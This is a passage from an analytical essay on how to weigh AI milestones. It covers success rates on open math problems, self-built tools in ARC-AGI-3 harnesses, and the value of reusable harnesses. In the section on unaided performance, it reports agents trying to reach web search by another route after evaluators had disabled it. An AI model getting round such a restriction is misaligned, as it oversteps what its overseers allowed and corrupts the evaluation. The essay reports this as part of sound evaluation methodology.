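| The 15 of those where no conjecture rules out an improvement | 8 | 53% |

Someone who picks problems from the literature without checking whether an improvement is possible should expect roughly the first success rate. The last rate is the relevant one for someone who has already set aside the solved problems and the probable dead ends.

Problems with known answers are still useful as tests, but a match is better evidence if the model could not simply have recalled the answer. AlphaEvolve matched the best answer on four of the six, but on three of those the model seems to have recognised a classical inequality and recalled its solution. The fourth was the block-stacking problem, which the team disguised as a scoring function for a list of numbers, and the model worked out the right formula within one or two rounds. AlphaEvolve fell short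 on the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, which the model did not seem to connect with the literature, and on the disguised version of the prime number theorem.

A count also weights large and tiny improvements equally. On one autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve raised the record from about 0.89 to 0.961. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, it lowered the record from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

The 34% is the share of problems on which this team eventually set a record with this harness, not the chance that a single run will succeed. The team could run a problem as many times as it liked, change the evaluator and add hints, such as the code it supplied for difference bases. Another team that gives less advice would probably have a lower success rate.

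### Why the interval is only indicative

The Wilson formula assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from one large pool of problems. Georgiev and colleagues instead chose problems from the literature, mostly because they could express each one as a search for an object with a good score. A literature-search system built on Google's Gemini model suggested the difference bases problem. We therefore can't infer from the interval how AlphaEvolve would do on a typical open problem in mathematics.

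Many of the problems are also related. The paper groups the first 30 under only 15 headings, and four of the eight clear improvements are under one of them, autocorrelation inequalities. Whatever made AlphaEvolve good at the first of these four problems probably helped with the other three.

One rough correction is to count headings instead of problems. Five of the 15 headings contain a clear improvement, a rate of 33% with an interval from 15% to 58%. Counting the 30 problems separately gives 27%, with an interval from 14% to 44%. The interval by heading is wider because the four related successes count as one. The correction is rough because a heading with five problems has more chances to contain a success than a heading with one.

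### How broad is the portfolio?

AlphaEvolve's 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but nearly all require the same type of answer. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is best at problems with a smooth score, where a slightly better object gets a slightly better score and the search can improve step by step, and that it sometimes does poorly on other problems. They also think it excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

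Even on a suitable problem, AlphaEvolve usually gives a limit on the answer from only one side. The kissing number in 11 dimensions, for example, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, so the number is at least 593. Proving an upper limit requires a different kind of argument, and the best upper limit proven was 868. The team had no way to use AlphaEvolve to find strong upper limits.

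The ARC Prize Foundation's 50% test for games that are too similar, mentioned earlier, also gives a way to compare two problems in a portfolio. If |*A*| and |*B*| are the lengths of separate programs for the two problems, and |*AB*| is the length of one program that solves both, the pair fails when

|*AB*| ≤ ½(|*A*| + |*B*|).

Suppose a program for packing 26 circles takes 80 lines and a program for 27 circles also takes 80. One 80-line program that accepts the number of circles as an input could solve both, so the pair fails the test. Suppose also that a program for the 16-point problem takes 60 lines and can share a 40-line optimiser with the 26-circle program. A joint program for these two problems needs 40 + 40 + 20 = 100 lines, which is above the threshold of 70, so this pair passes.

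The test is easy to pass. If *A* and *B* are already as short as possible, a joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two, because it also has to solve the problem that the longer one solves, so the test catches only pairs that are almost duplicates. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice it may catch somewhat more. The saving itself, 1 − |*AB*|/(|*A*| + |*B*|), is more informative than a pass or a fail for judging a portfolio. It is zero when the programs share nothing and about 50% when they are duplicates. In the circles and points example it is about 29%.

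Georgiev and colleagues partly follow this logic when counting problems. They had AlphaEvolve write one program for hundreds of variants of the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, and they list these as one problem. But they list five problems about the roots of polynomials separately, although they reused much of the same set-up.

AlphaEvolve reportedly works best on a large group of loosely related problems, and gets better results when one experiment covers several related cases. Its success rate on a portfolio with many related problems may therefore overstate what someone with a single isolated problem should expect.

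### Open Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects in a public database. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that they vary widely in difficulty, which complicates using them as a ready-made portfolio. Some are central to whole fields, while many others never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort.

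A Google DeepMind project used AI screening and then human expert evaluation to go through 700 conjectures that the database listed as open. It produced a result for 13 of them, or 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this is not a success rate for proving new results, because some of the 13 were existing solutions that the AI found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open. Finding an existing solution and proving something new are different abilities, so they need separate counts.

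In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The ARC Prize Foundation guards against similar overlap by requiring each game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. The equivalent check for a mathematical portfolio is a literature search for each success.

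A public wiki also tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It is a useful record of successes, but *From Solvers to Research* points out that it doesn't give the number of problems people attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and hard, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Each attempt had a budget of $300, and a computer checked every solution. The success rate was 3%, which works out to about $10,000 per solved problem. Only the newest model in the test solved any.

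Five of the 68 problems, or 7%, are no longer open. This is higher than 3% probably because the researchers ran additional experiments in which some problems got more attempts than others. The share of problems that somebody eventually solves will usually be higher than the success rate per attempt, and a report should give both.

The 3% rate in the Erdős test isn't directly comparable to AlphaEvolve's 34%, because AlphaEvolve got credit for improving a number in the third or sixth decimal place, while a model in the Erdős test had to settle the whole question. The Erdős test is also better evidence of performance on hard open problems, since an outside expert chose the problems before the runs began and every attempt had the same budget.

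Google DeepMind ran another system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests other models on the same conjectures, notes that Google DeepMind reported solving 44 but published proofs of 38. Outsiders could notice this difference because the proofs were public. The success rate is 8.9% by the first count and 7.7% by the second.

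*OEIS Open* also tested whether access to the mathematical literature or a more complex harness changed how many conjectures the models solved. Neither did, on a subset of 100 conjectures with $200 to spend on each. The paper also plots the share of conjectures solved against the money spent on each one, so a reader can estimate the success rate at a smaller budget, whereas most announcements give the rate at only one budget.

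### OpenAI's release of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model worked on about 4,000 problems by OpenAI's own count, and the company arranged what came out in 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats each group as one problem and breaks the results down further.

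| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with at least some progress | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete computer-checked proof | About 156 | 4% |

Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 would give 18%, but that would count some problems more than once. Chance adds little uncertainty with this many attempts, and the Wilson interval for the 9% figure runs from about 8% to 10%. The definition of success matters much more than chance. The numbers can also change after publication. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

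OpenAI seems to have used nearly the same set-up for every problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. This makes it unlikely that each problem had its own harness. But a prompt can contain hints, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

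The success rate should exclude the most famous result in the release, because OpenAI says it did not come from its standard procedure. In that result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had excluded zeros from a whole strip of the region where they might lie. Removing it leaves 371 successes out of 4,000, which still rounds to 9%. But someone who wants to know what the model can do with one prompt and three hours should not use the zeta result as an example.

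For the same reason, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier can't simply go in the same table. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that the solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. The October release is much better evidence of what a standard set-up can do across many problems, because the Navier–Stokes solution shows what a very large effort can achieve on one.

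The release covers number theory, algebraic geometry, theoretical computer science and other fields, and only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The rest include many general proofs, which AlphaEvolve's loop could not have produced by itself. The results are therefore broader than AlphaEvolve's in both subject and type of answer. Readers would need the names of the roughly 3,600 other problems to tell whether the model failed evenly across all fields or at nearly everything in some of them, since a 9% success rate is consistent with either.

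### The unit-distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than *n*, or more precisely, no faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by using algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

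OpenAI (2026) said that a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, given it a harness for searching through proof strategies, or targeted this problem in particular. This was one of a collection of Erdős problems on which the company was testing the model.

That description answers the main objection to a bespoke harness, because nobody had tailored anything to the unit-distance problem. It also implies that the problem was one of a collection, but the announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection or the results on the others, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

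A reported success is hard to interpret without the number of problems attempted. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each problem and tries *k* of them independently, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, this probability is 10% for ten problems, 63% for 100 and 99.9% for 700. One success in ten problems would suggest a fairly high success rate, but one in 700 would be unsurprising even if the model failed 99% of the time.

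After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing. The resulting success rate covers repeated attempts at one problem that the company already knew a model could solve. It shows how reliable the discovery was and whether luck played a large part, but not how often the same model would solve a different problem.

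*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, has the same gap. Its results range from the difficulty of a problem about lattices to the greatest possible volume of certain convex shapes, so luck on one kind of problem can't explain them all. OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted, did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. The October release was more informative because it included the number of problems attempted.

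### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge discovered the proof "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the proof-checking language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

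Not knowing how many problems were attempted matters less for the Riemann hypothesis proof than for the unit-distance result. Most people heard of the unit-distance problem because a model had solved it, and OpenAI could have announced a success on some other Erdős problem instead. The Riemann hypothesis was already the most famous open problem in mathematics. Very few problems are comparable, so the proof can't be one lucky success picked from hundreds of equally famous targets. It is also extremely strong evidence that a person and an AI system can together prove something that had resisted mathematicians since 1859.

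The proof is much weaker evidence that the same method would work on another problem, because Alpöge was part of the method. "Working with Claude" could mean that he chose the overall strategy and Claude filled in the details, or that Claude found the strategy and he mainly decided which attempts to continue. The 17 million lines don't show who had the ideas, because a valid proof would look the same either way. An inventory for this result would have to list the ideas Alpöge supplied, the mistakes he caught and the approaches he told Claude to drop.

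Researchers also can't keep a mathematician unchanged while testing him on a list of held-out problems. But they could give several mathematicians the same model and the same open problems, then report every outcome. If only Alpöge succeeded, the success would probably depend on expertise the others lacked. If most of them succeeded, the model and its harness would deserve more of the credit.

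## When the model writes the task-specific part itself

Alpöge supplied the expertise for the Riemann hypothesis, but in some harnesses the model supplies the specialized part. People write a general harness that can run code, and the model uses it to build tools for the specific problem. The finished system looks bespoke, although no person tailored it to that problem, so sorting harnesses into bespoke and reusable doesn't settle how to count the result.

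### Astra's scripts for a maze game

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the Duke team's harness with a searchable log of every move, and gave it a sandbox for running code. On tu93, the maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find its way around. It then added combat rules in combat_solver.py and a model of the patrols in patrol_solver.py, and used sync_state.py to check its predictions against the board. It built a different set of tools for each game. Astra also specialized its written notes, using its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to a coloured mechanism.

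ARC Prize reads the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That difference is a good reason not to compare these results with human scores, but it doesn't make the scripts outside help, since Astra wrote them.

People did supply some advice. PRO-LONG's published prompt, about 30 lines long, mentions that most games have a step budget or timer. It also suggests finding connected shapes on the board and guessing which are the player, the walls and the goals. If ARC Prize kept this prompt, it probably influenced Astra's board parsers. But the prompt is the same for every ARC-AGI-3 game and contains nothing about combat or patrols. Fox and colleagues wrote a different prompt for NetHack, with tips on hunger, prayer and shopkeepers.

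Another harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines that makes the model write and maintain a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, against 41.2% for PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. The difference in score could be due to chance, because WorldModeler played each game only once. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote a simulator without being told to. On the game m0r0 it used one to plan routes of more than 50 moves.

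AlphaEvolve's search mode is similar because the model writes the specialized search programs, but its users still control the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, lets the model rewrite the code that sets the search strategy. It treats everything else as fixed mathematics, and changing that would change what the experiment means. In ARC-AGI-3, the game provides the score, so nobody has to write an evaluator for each game.

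*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by contrast, describes a harness for Pokémon Blue in which the model could call on a pathfinder and a boulder-puzzle strategist, both copies of Gemini with specialized prompts. Gemini did the reasoning, but the prompts came from someone who knew the game contained boulder puzzles.

### Letting a model revise its harness during a game

ARC Prize gives no score for Astra in PRO-LONG, so its scripts alone don't show how much self-made tools help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with up to 2,000 actions per game. They started from VISTA, a harness that shows the model pictures of the board, and compared three versions:

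- In the fixed version, the model could not change the harness.
- In the memory version, it could keep a guide to the game and a scratchpad for the current level.
- In the full version, it could also write skills (instructions to itself), tools (programs) and hooks (rules that run when a certain event occurs).

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Model company's own coding harness, for reference | 44.3 | 4.6 |
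| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Full | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The models relied mostly on tools and hardly ever wrote hooks. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, while Terra wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times.

The game tr87 shows what a tool can add. The player must match small symbols, which Terra misread from the picture. When Terra could revise only its memory, it recorded its failed guesses and spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level. In the full version, it wrote a program that extracted each symbol exactly and compared symbols under rotation and reflection. It then solved that level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256. Opus finished another game, lp85, with either version, but needed 271 actions with memory alone and 104 with tools. The human baseline was 388.

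Opus scored higher with the full harness than with the fixed one on 19 games, the same on two and lower on four. One of the four was tu93, where Opus scored 91.9 with the full harness and 100 with the fixed one. A drop that small on one game may well be chance, but the perfect score shows that a strong model can solve tu93 without building its own tools.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of saving programs from the effect of running them. The memory version gave the model no way to examine the board with code, so part of the gain probably came from being able to run programs at all. An experiment by Fox and colleagues supports this. When they deleted GPT-5.5's files after every call, including any tools it had written, its PRO-LONG score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. When they let it read files but not search them or run code, it scored 23.1%. However, PRO-LONG's log also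 records earlier tool calls, so some of the deleted code may have survived there.

### The same idea on Terminal-Bench

Revising the harness helped much less on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Wang and colleagues allowed each method five attempts per task and averaged the results over three models. The table shows the scores when the models couldn't see the results of the tests that decide success.

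| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, with the model choosing the best | 72.3% |
| Revise one harness for all tasks | 67.4% |
| Revise a separate harness for each task | 71.8% |

Giving the models the test results raised the scores, but simple retries still did at least as well on average. In another test, Wang and colleagues revised a harness using 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version and ran it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

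Many of the revisions recorded a fix for a single task, such as which version of a program to install. A competent model could often have rediscovered the fix within one attempt. Wang and colleagues also point out that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. A command line already lets a model write programs, so the fixed harness may have provided most of what the models needed.

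### Continual Harness

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that revises itself without restarting the game. The model can edit its prompt, memory, skills and subagents (helpers that work separately on part of the task). The Refiner, a separate model call, regularly rereads the record of play and updates all four. The test compared this harness with Hermes, another harness that can save skills, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in both. Each harness played the 25 public games once.

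| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Average actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

In Continual Harness, 62% of actions came from saved skills. Hermes used 86% of its tool calls to run code and only 0.07% to save skills or memories, so the model kept rewriting similar programs.

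Different stopping rules explain some of the gap. Continual Harness abandoned a game when the model used more than five times the human baseline of actions on one level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Stopping early saved money and kept very slow levels out of the average in the last row. The abandoned levels themselves would probably have added few points, because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a level that takes five times the baseline earns only (1/5)² = 4% of full credit. The published results don't show how Hermes would have done under the same rule.

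### Does it matter who supplies the specialization?

A specialized part counts against generality if people supply it, because they have to supply another one for the next problem. It counts in favour if the system produces it unaided, since the system can probably produce another. In Chollet's terms, the Pokémon boulder prompt is a prior, whereas patrol_solver.py looks like a skill that Astra acquired by playing.

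One objection is that people still design the outer harness, often with the benchmark in mind. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten's team changed when Continual Harness rebuilds its prompt, made the Refiner run after each completed level or lost game, and added a confidence rating to each memory. NVIDIA ran its general-purpose agent AVO on the benchmark without a special game-modelling layer, but borrowed parts of the task interface from VISTA. None of these choices reveals a game's rules, but they may suit ARC-AGI-3 better than other kinds of task.

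*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) measured how much such human design still adds. Its general agent used the same code, prompts and tools on ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and Terminal-Bench. A specialized agent, made for ARC-AGI-3, organized its records by level and attempt, had to maintain a written model of the game, and used a script to reset the game after a loss. The specialized agent had no extra information about the games' rules, and the general agent could organize its work in the same way. Rodionov also tested the general agent with only the reset script added.

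| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With reset script | Specialized agent | Gap between general and specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 | 18.33 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 | 18.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 | 14.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 | 6.89 |

The general agent did not close the whole gap on its own, even when the missing part was as simple as a reset rule already stated in its instructions. The gap was smallest at the strongest setting, perhaps because the model organized its own work better, but also because a score of 91 left less room for improvement.

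The model may also have learned the specialization in training, and this objection is harder to answer. The public games, including tu93, came out in March 2026 and Astra in September, so its training data could have included similar games or other people's solvers. A log shows when Astra wrote patrol_solver.py, but we can't tell from it where the idea came from. Astra probably didn't just remember the public games, because its score on the semi-private ones was also near-perfect, but it could still have practised on many similar games.

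Such practice can still produce a useful ability, but somebody has to test it on different tasks. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains one model to propose harness revisions for another, then tests the first model on families of tasks left out of the training. If its revisions still help there, the model has learned something about revising harnesses in general.

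"Unaided" must also mean that the model did not look up a solution. Rodionov switched off the agent's built-in web search and hid the games' names, but the agent could still reach web search another way. The logs recorded attempts to do so in 15 of 8,424 runs. Rodionov excluded all five groups of runs that contained an attempt.

Building tools during a task also takes time and money, and the model may have to start again on the next task. Wang and colleagues tested this on five complex games in which the model writes a program that plays the game. The model had 12 hours for each game, including any time it spent revising the harness. After two hours, GPT-5.4 was doing worse on four of the five games when it revised its harness than when the harness was fixed. In a transport-business game, it had 20.6 points with revision and 49.5 without. By the end, it was ahead with revision on three of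 the five games, but not on the transport-business game.

Specialized harnesses written by people weren't cheaper to run in these studies. Rodionov's specialized agent cost about 1.5 to 4.5 times as much in tokens as the general one. Fox and colleagues spent $1,750 to reach 97.4% with PRO-LONG, taking the better of up to two runs per game. Schema reached 99.0%, and the runs retained for that result cost $6,447. Neither dollar figure includes the hours people spent designing the harness.

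How much a model's use of resources counts against generality depends on the resource. Tools the model wrote itself often reduced the number of actions, as on lp85, but required extra computing, which the ARC-AGI-3 score ignores. Using a lot of computing counts mainly against usefulness.

### A rule for judging each part

A judge can apply the argument by recording in the inventory who wrote each task-specific part and when. *Self-Harness* (2026) distinguishes three possible authors of a harness revision: human engineers, a stronger outside agent, and the agent that uses the harness. For timing, the judge needs to know whether the author wrote the part before the tested model saw the task, during its first attempt, or after an earlier attempt.

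| Task-specific part | Who wrote it | When | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon boulder-puzzle prompt | People | Before the model reached the puzzles | Against generality |
| PRO-LONG's advice about grid games | People | Before play, with ARC-AGI-3 in mind | Against generality beyond such games |
| AlphaEvolve's search programs | The model | During the run, with an evaluator and sometimes hints from people | For generality, less whatever came from the hints |
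| Astra's scripts for tu93 | The model | During play | For generality, unless it learned them in training |
| Terminal-Bench fixes | The model | After earlier attempts at the same task | As the result of several attempts, not one |

A task-specific part written by one model can still be outside help for another, so knowing that no person wrote it is not enough to judge how general a result is. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Those manuals were outside help for Gemini, so its score is weak evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar game alone.

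The judge also needs a record of the run, because finished code can look the same whoever wrote it. For tr87, Wang and colleagues trace Terra's first symbol-reading tools to turn 1 and its matching program to turn 32, at the start of the second level. If developers publish only the final tools, the judge can't credit the model with making them.

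## How much weight reusability should carry

An inventory, a held-out test and a full count of attempts can show whether a harness carries over to other problems, but not how much that should matter. There is a good case for making reusability the deciding question and giving a milestone little weight if its harness worked on only one problem, though for some purposes this gives the wrong answer.

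### The case for making it the deciding question

People often read about a milestone to learn what AI will be able to do next. A harness that ran unchanged on many problems gives them a success rate to start from, which a success with a bespoke harness does not. AlphaEvolve improved on 23 results in 67 attempts, so a mathematician with a similar problem and similar help might expect about a one-in-three chance of success.

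Reuse also helps to separate what a system can do from what its engineers know. In an extreme example, ARC Prize entered a "Human Intelligence Harness" on its own *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where it scored 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize describes the harness as containing as much human intelligence as possible, so the score mostly reflects what its designers knew. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that ARC Prize adapted to the same games, scored 5.2%. The leaderboard doesn't list the models these two entries used, so the harnesses may not explain the whole difference. Engineers can't put knowledge of a game into a harness before they have seen the game, so a frozen harness's score on new games is a better measure of the system.

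The remaining argument is that a reusable harness reduces the human work behind each new result.

### Hours of work per success

Suppose people spend *F* hours building a harness and *s* hours setting up each problem. If they try *N* problems and succeed on a share *p* of them, the human effort per success is

(*F* + *Ns*) / (*Np*).

The numbers below are a toy example. The set-up time of 4 hours and the success rate of 0.3 are loosely based on AlphaEvolve. The building time of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, is invented.

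| Problems tried (*N*) | Total hours | Expected successes | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,004 | 0.3 | 6,680 |
| 10 | 2,040 | 3 | 680 |
| 67 | 2,268 | 20.1 | 113 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 150 | 27 |

For someone deciding whether to try another problem, the 2,000 hours are already spent. The next success should take *s*/*p*, or about 13 hours, however many problems came before it.

Now suppose the same engineers could build a bespoke harness for each problem in 200 hours and succeed 60% of the time. Each success would take 200/0.6, or about 333 hours. The reusable harness would take less work per success only if there were at least 21 problems. With fewer, bespoke harnesses would take less work and succeed more often, so a team with only five problems would have no reason to want a reusable one.

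The formula counts only people's time, not computing costs. It also assumes that checking an answer takes no longer than the set-up time allows. For a long mathematical proof, checking could easily take more hours than everything else combined.

### A bespoke harness can show that a model has an ability

One success is enough to show that something is possible, even if the harness fails on every other task. The ARC Prize Foundation used the Duke harness this way. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to almost full marks on a variant of TR87, so the foundation concluded that neither the model's reading of the grid nor the interface format was holding the model back.

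A general-purpose harness can also hide an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, so anyone who relied only on the official score would have underestimated the model.

The best reply is that a success is evidence about the model only if the model, rather than the harness, produced it. The perfect score of the foundation's replay harness, for example, is no evidence about any model. Researchers can check this by keeping the harness and replacing the model with a much weaker one or with random choices. If the score hardly changes, the ability was in the harness, but if it collapses, the model contributed something the harness could not supply.

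Even then, the result shows only what the model can do with the help it received. The Duke result supports the claim that Opus 4.6 can solve this game when it can search a record of its moves with code, but not the broader claim that it can solve the game. A bespoke harness deserves full credit for showing that something is possible, as long as the claim mentions that help.

### A harness may carry over only to similar problems

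AlphaEvolve ran on 67 problems, but in nearly all of them the goal was to find an object that a program could score. A harness can therefore be reused on many problems and still be useless for most of mathematics. Calling such a harness "reusable" without saying which kinds of problems it works on would overstate how general it is.

This is a reason to state the range of the evidence, but a success rate on construction problems still helps predict success on the next one. In the toy example, what matters is whether there are at least 21 problems of the right kind that somebody wants to solve, and mathematics clearly has that many construction problems.

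ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model an artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. The adapter's features also run in ChatGPT and Codex, so people can use the harness outside these games, but the 99.9% result applies only to the games.

### The set-up may matter more than the loop

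Gideoni and colleagues tested a simple method that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs. On six of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper, it matched or beat the much more complex ShinkaEvolve with the same budget and prompts. If almost any loop will do, making a particular loop reusable may not be much of an achievement. People who know how to state a problem so that a search can make progress on it would be harder to find than a good loop.

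This objection is largely right about who deserves the credit. It does less to undermine reusability as a basis for prediction, because a simple loop that anyone can run is even easier to apply to the next problem. It does mean that a reader should give more weight to the quality of the set-up and the time it takes than to the sophistication of the reused code. In the toy example, suppose people spend 8 hours on each set-up instead of 4, and the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The effort per success over 67 problems then falls from 113 hours to 63, with no change to the harness.

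### Danger and economic value

For some decisions, one working system is enough reason to act. A harness that can break into one widely used program could do enormous damage even if it could do nothing else, and only one group has to build it because software is easy to copy. Waiting for evidence that the harness works on other tasks would be a mistake if the harm could come first.

Leaving harnesses out of a safety test can mislead people in the same way. TNW mentions that a cheap harness changed the consulting firm Booz Allen's ranking of AI threats. A model that looks harmless in a minimal harness may be harmful in one that an attacker has spent a month on.

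Reusability still matters for judging how far the danger extends. In the toy example, ten more successes would take about 3,300 hours with bespoke harnesses and about 130 with the existing reusable one. If the successes were break-ins to different kinds of system, only well-staffed groups could carry out the attacks with bespoke harnesses, and defenders could fix one weakness at a time. A safety team should act on a single demonstration and use evidence about reuse to estimate how many other systems are at risk.

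A narrow harness can also be economically valuable, since a company can use it thousands of times. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Most are specialized systems with forecasting harnesses built by startups. Alexander notes that a team of expert human forecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so these systems are valuable even if they can only forecast. Their limits matter to a customer only when the customer needs an unfamiliar kind of forecast, such as a conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chances of another.

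### Will harnesses matter less as models improve?

Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasters. If most bespoke harnesses have a lead that short, it may hardly matter whether a milestone was reached with one, because a model in an ordinary harness will soon reach it too.

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026), a blog analysis of coding agents, gives some support to this idea. It uses results from the financial software company Ramp, which ran models in their own companies' harnesses and in a generic one that gave them only a command line. The analysis compares each of 13 models' change in success rate between the two harnesses with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The table shows the three models that lost most and the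 three that lost least.

| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

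Stronger models tended to lose less, but the evidence is weak. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation between models (R² = 0.304). The *p*-value is 0.051, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in 20 if strength made no difference. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Luna and Terra, both from OpenAI, lost the same amount although Terra's index is twice as high. The two models that did best in the generic harness both come from Anthropic, so part of the pattern may reflect how each company trains its models.

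The comparison also tests whether a harness fits a model, which is different from whether it fits a task. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) comes closer to testing fit to a task. Jain asked coding agents to build a small web service for finding products, ten times with specifications, examples and tools for testing their work as they went, and ten times without this help. An application counted as a success only if it started and passed all 178 tests in a separate suite.

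| Model | Successes without the help | Successes with it | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.41 without, $2.68 with |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.27 with |

The extra harness made Sol, the stronger model, almost seven times as expensive to run, with no visible benefit. It made the cheaper model's results reliable, at a cost per run a third lower than Sol's without the harness. But Sol had no room to improve on this task. The harness might have helped Sol on a harder one, and a single task isn't enough to establish how hard it would have to be.

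Weaker models don't always need more specialized help. According to ARC Prize, the company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of its 2026 competition using Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model. The team kept its harness light and found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse, while letting it improvise in Python worked better. The third-placed entrant built a system for generating and comparing several possible moves, but got its best score with that system switched off.

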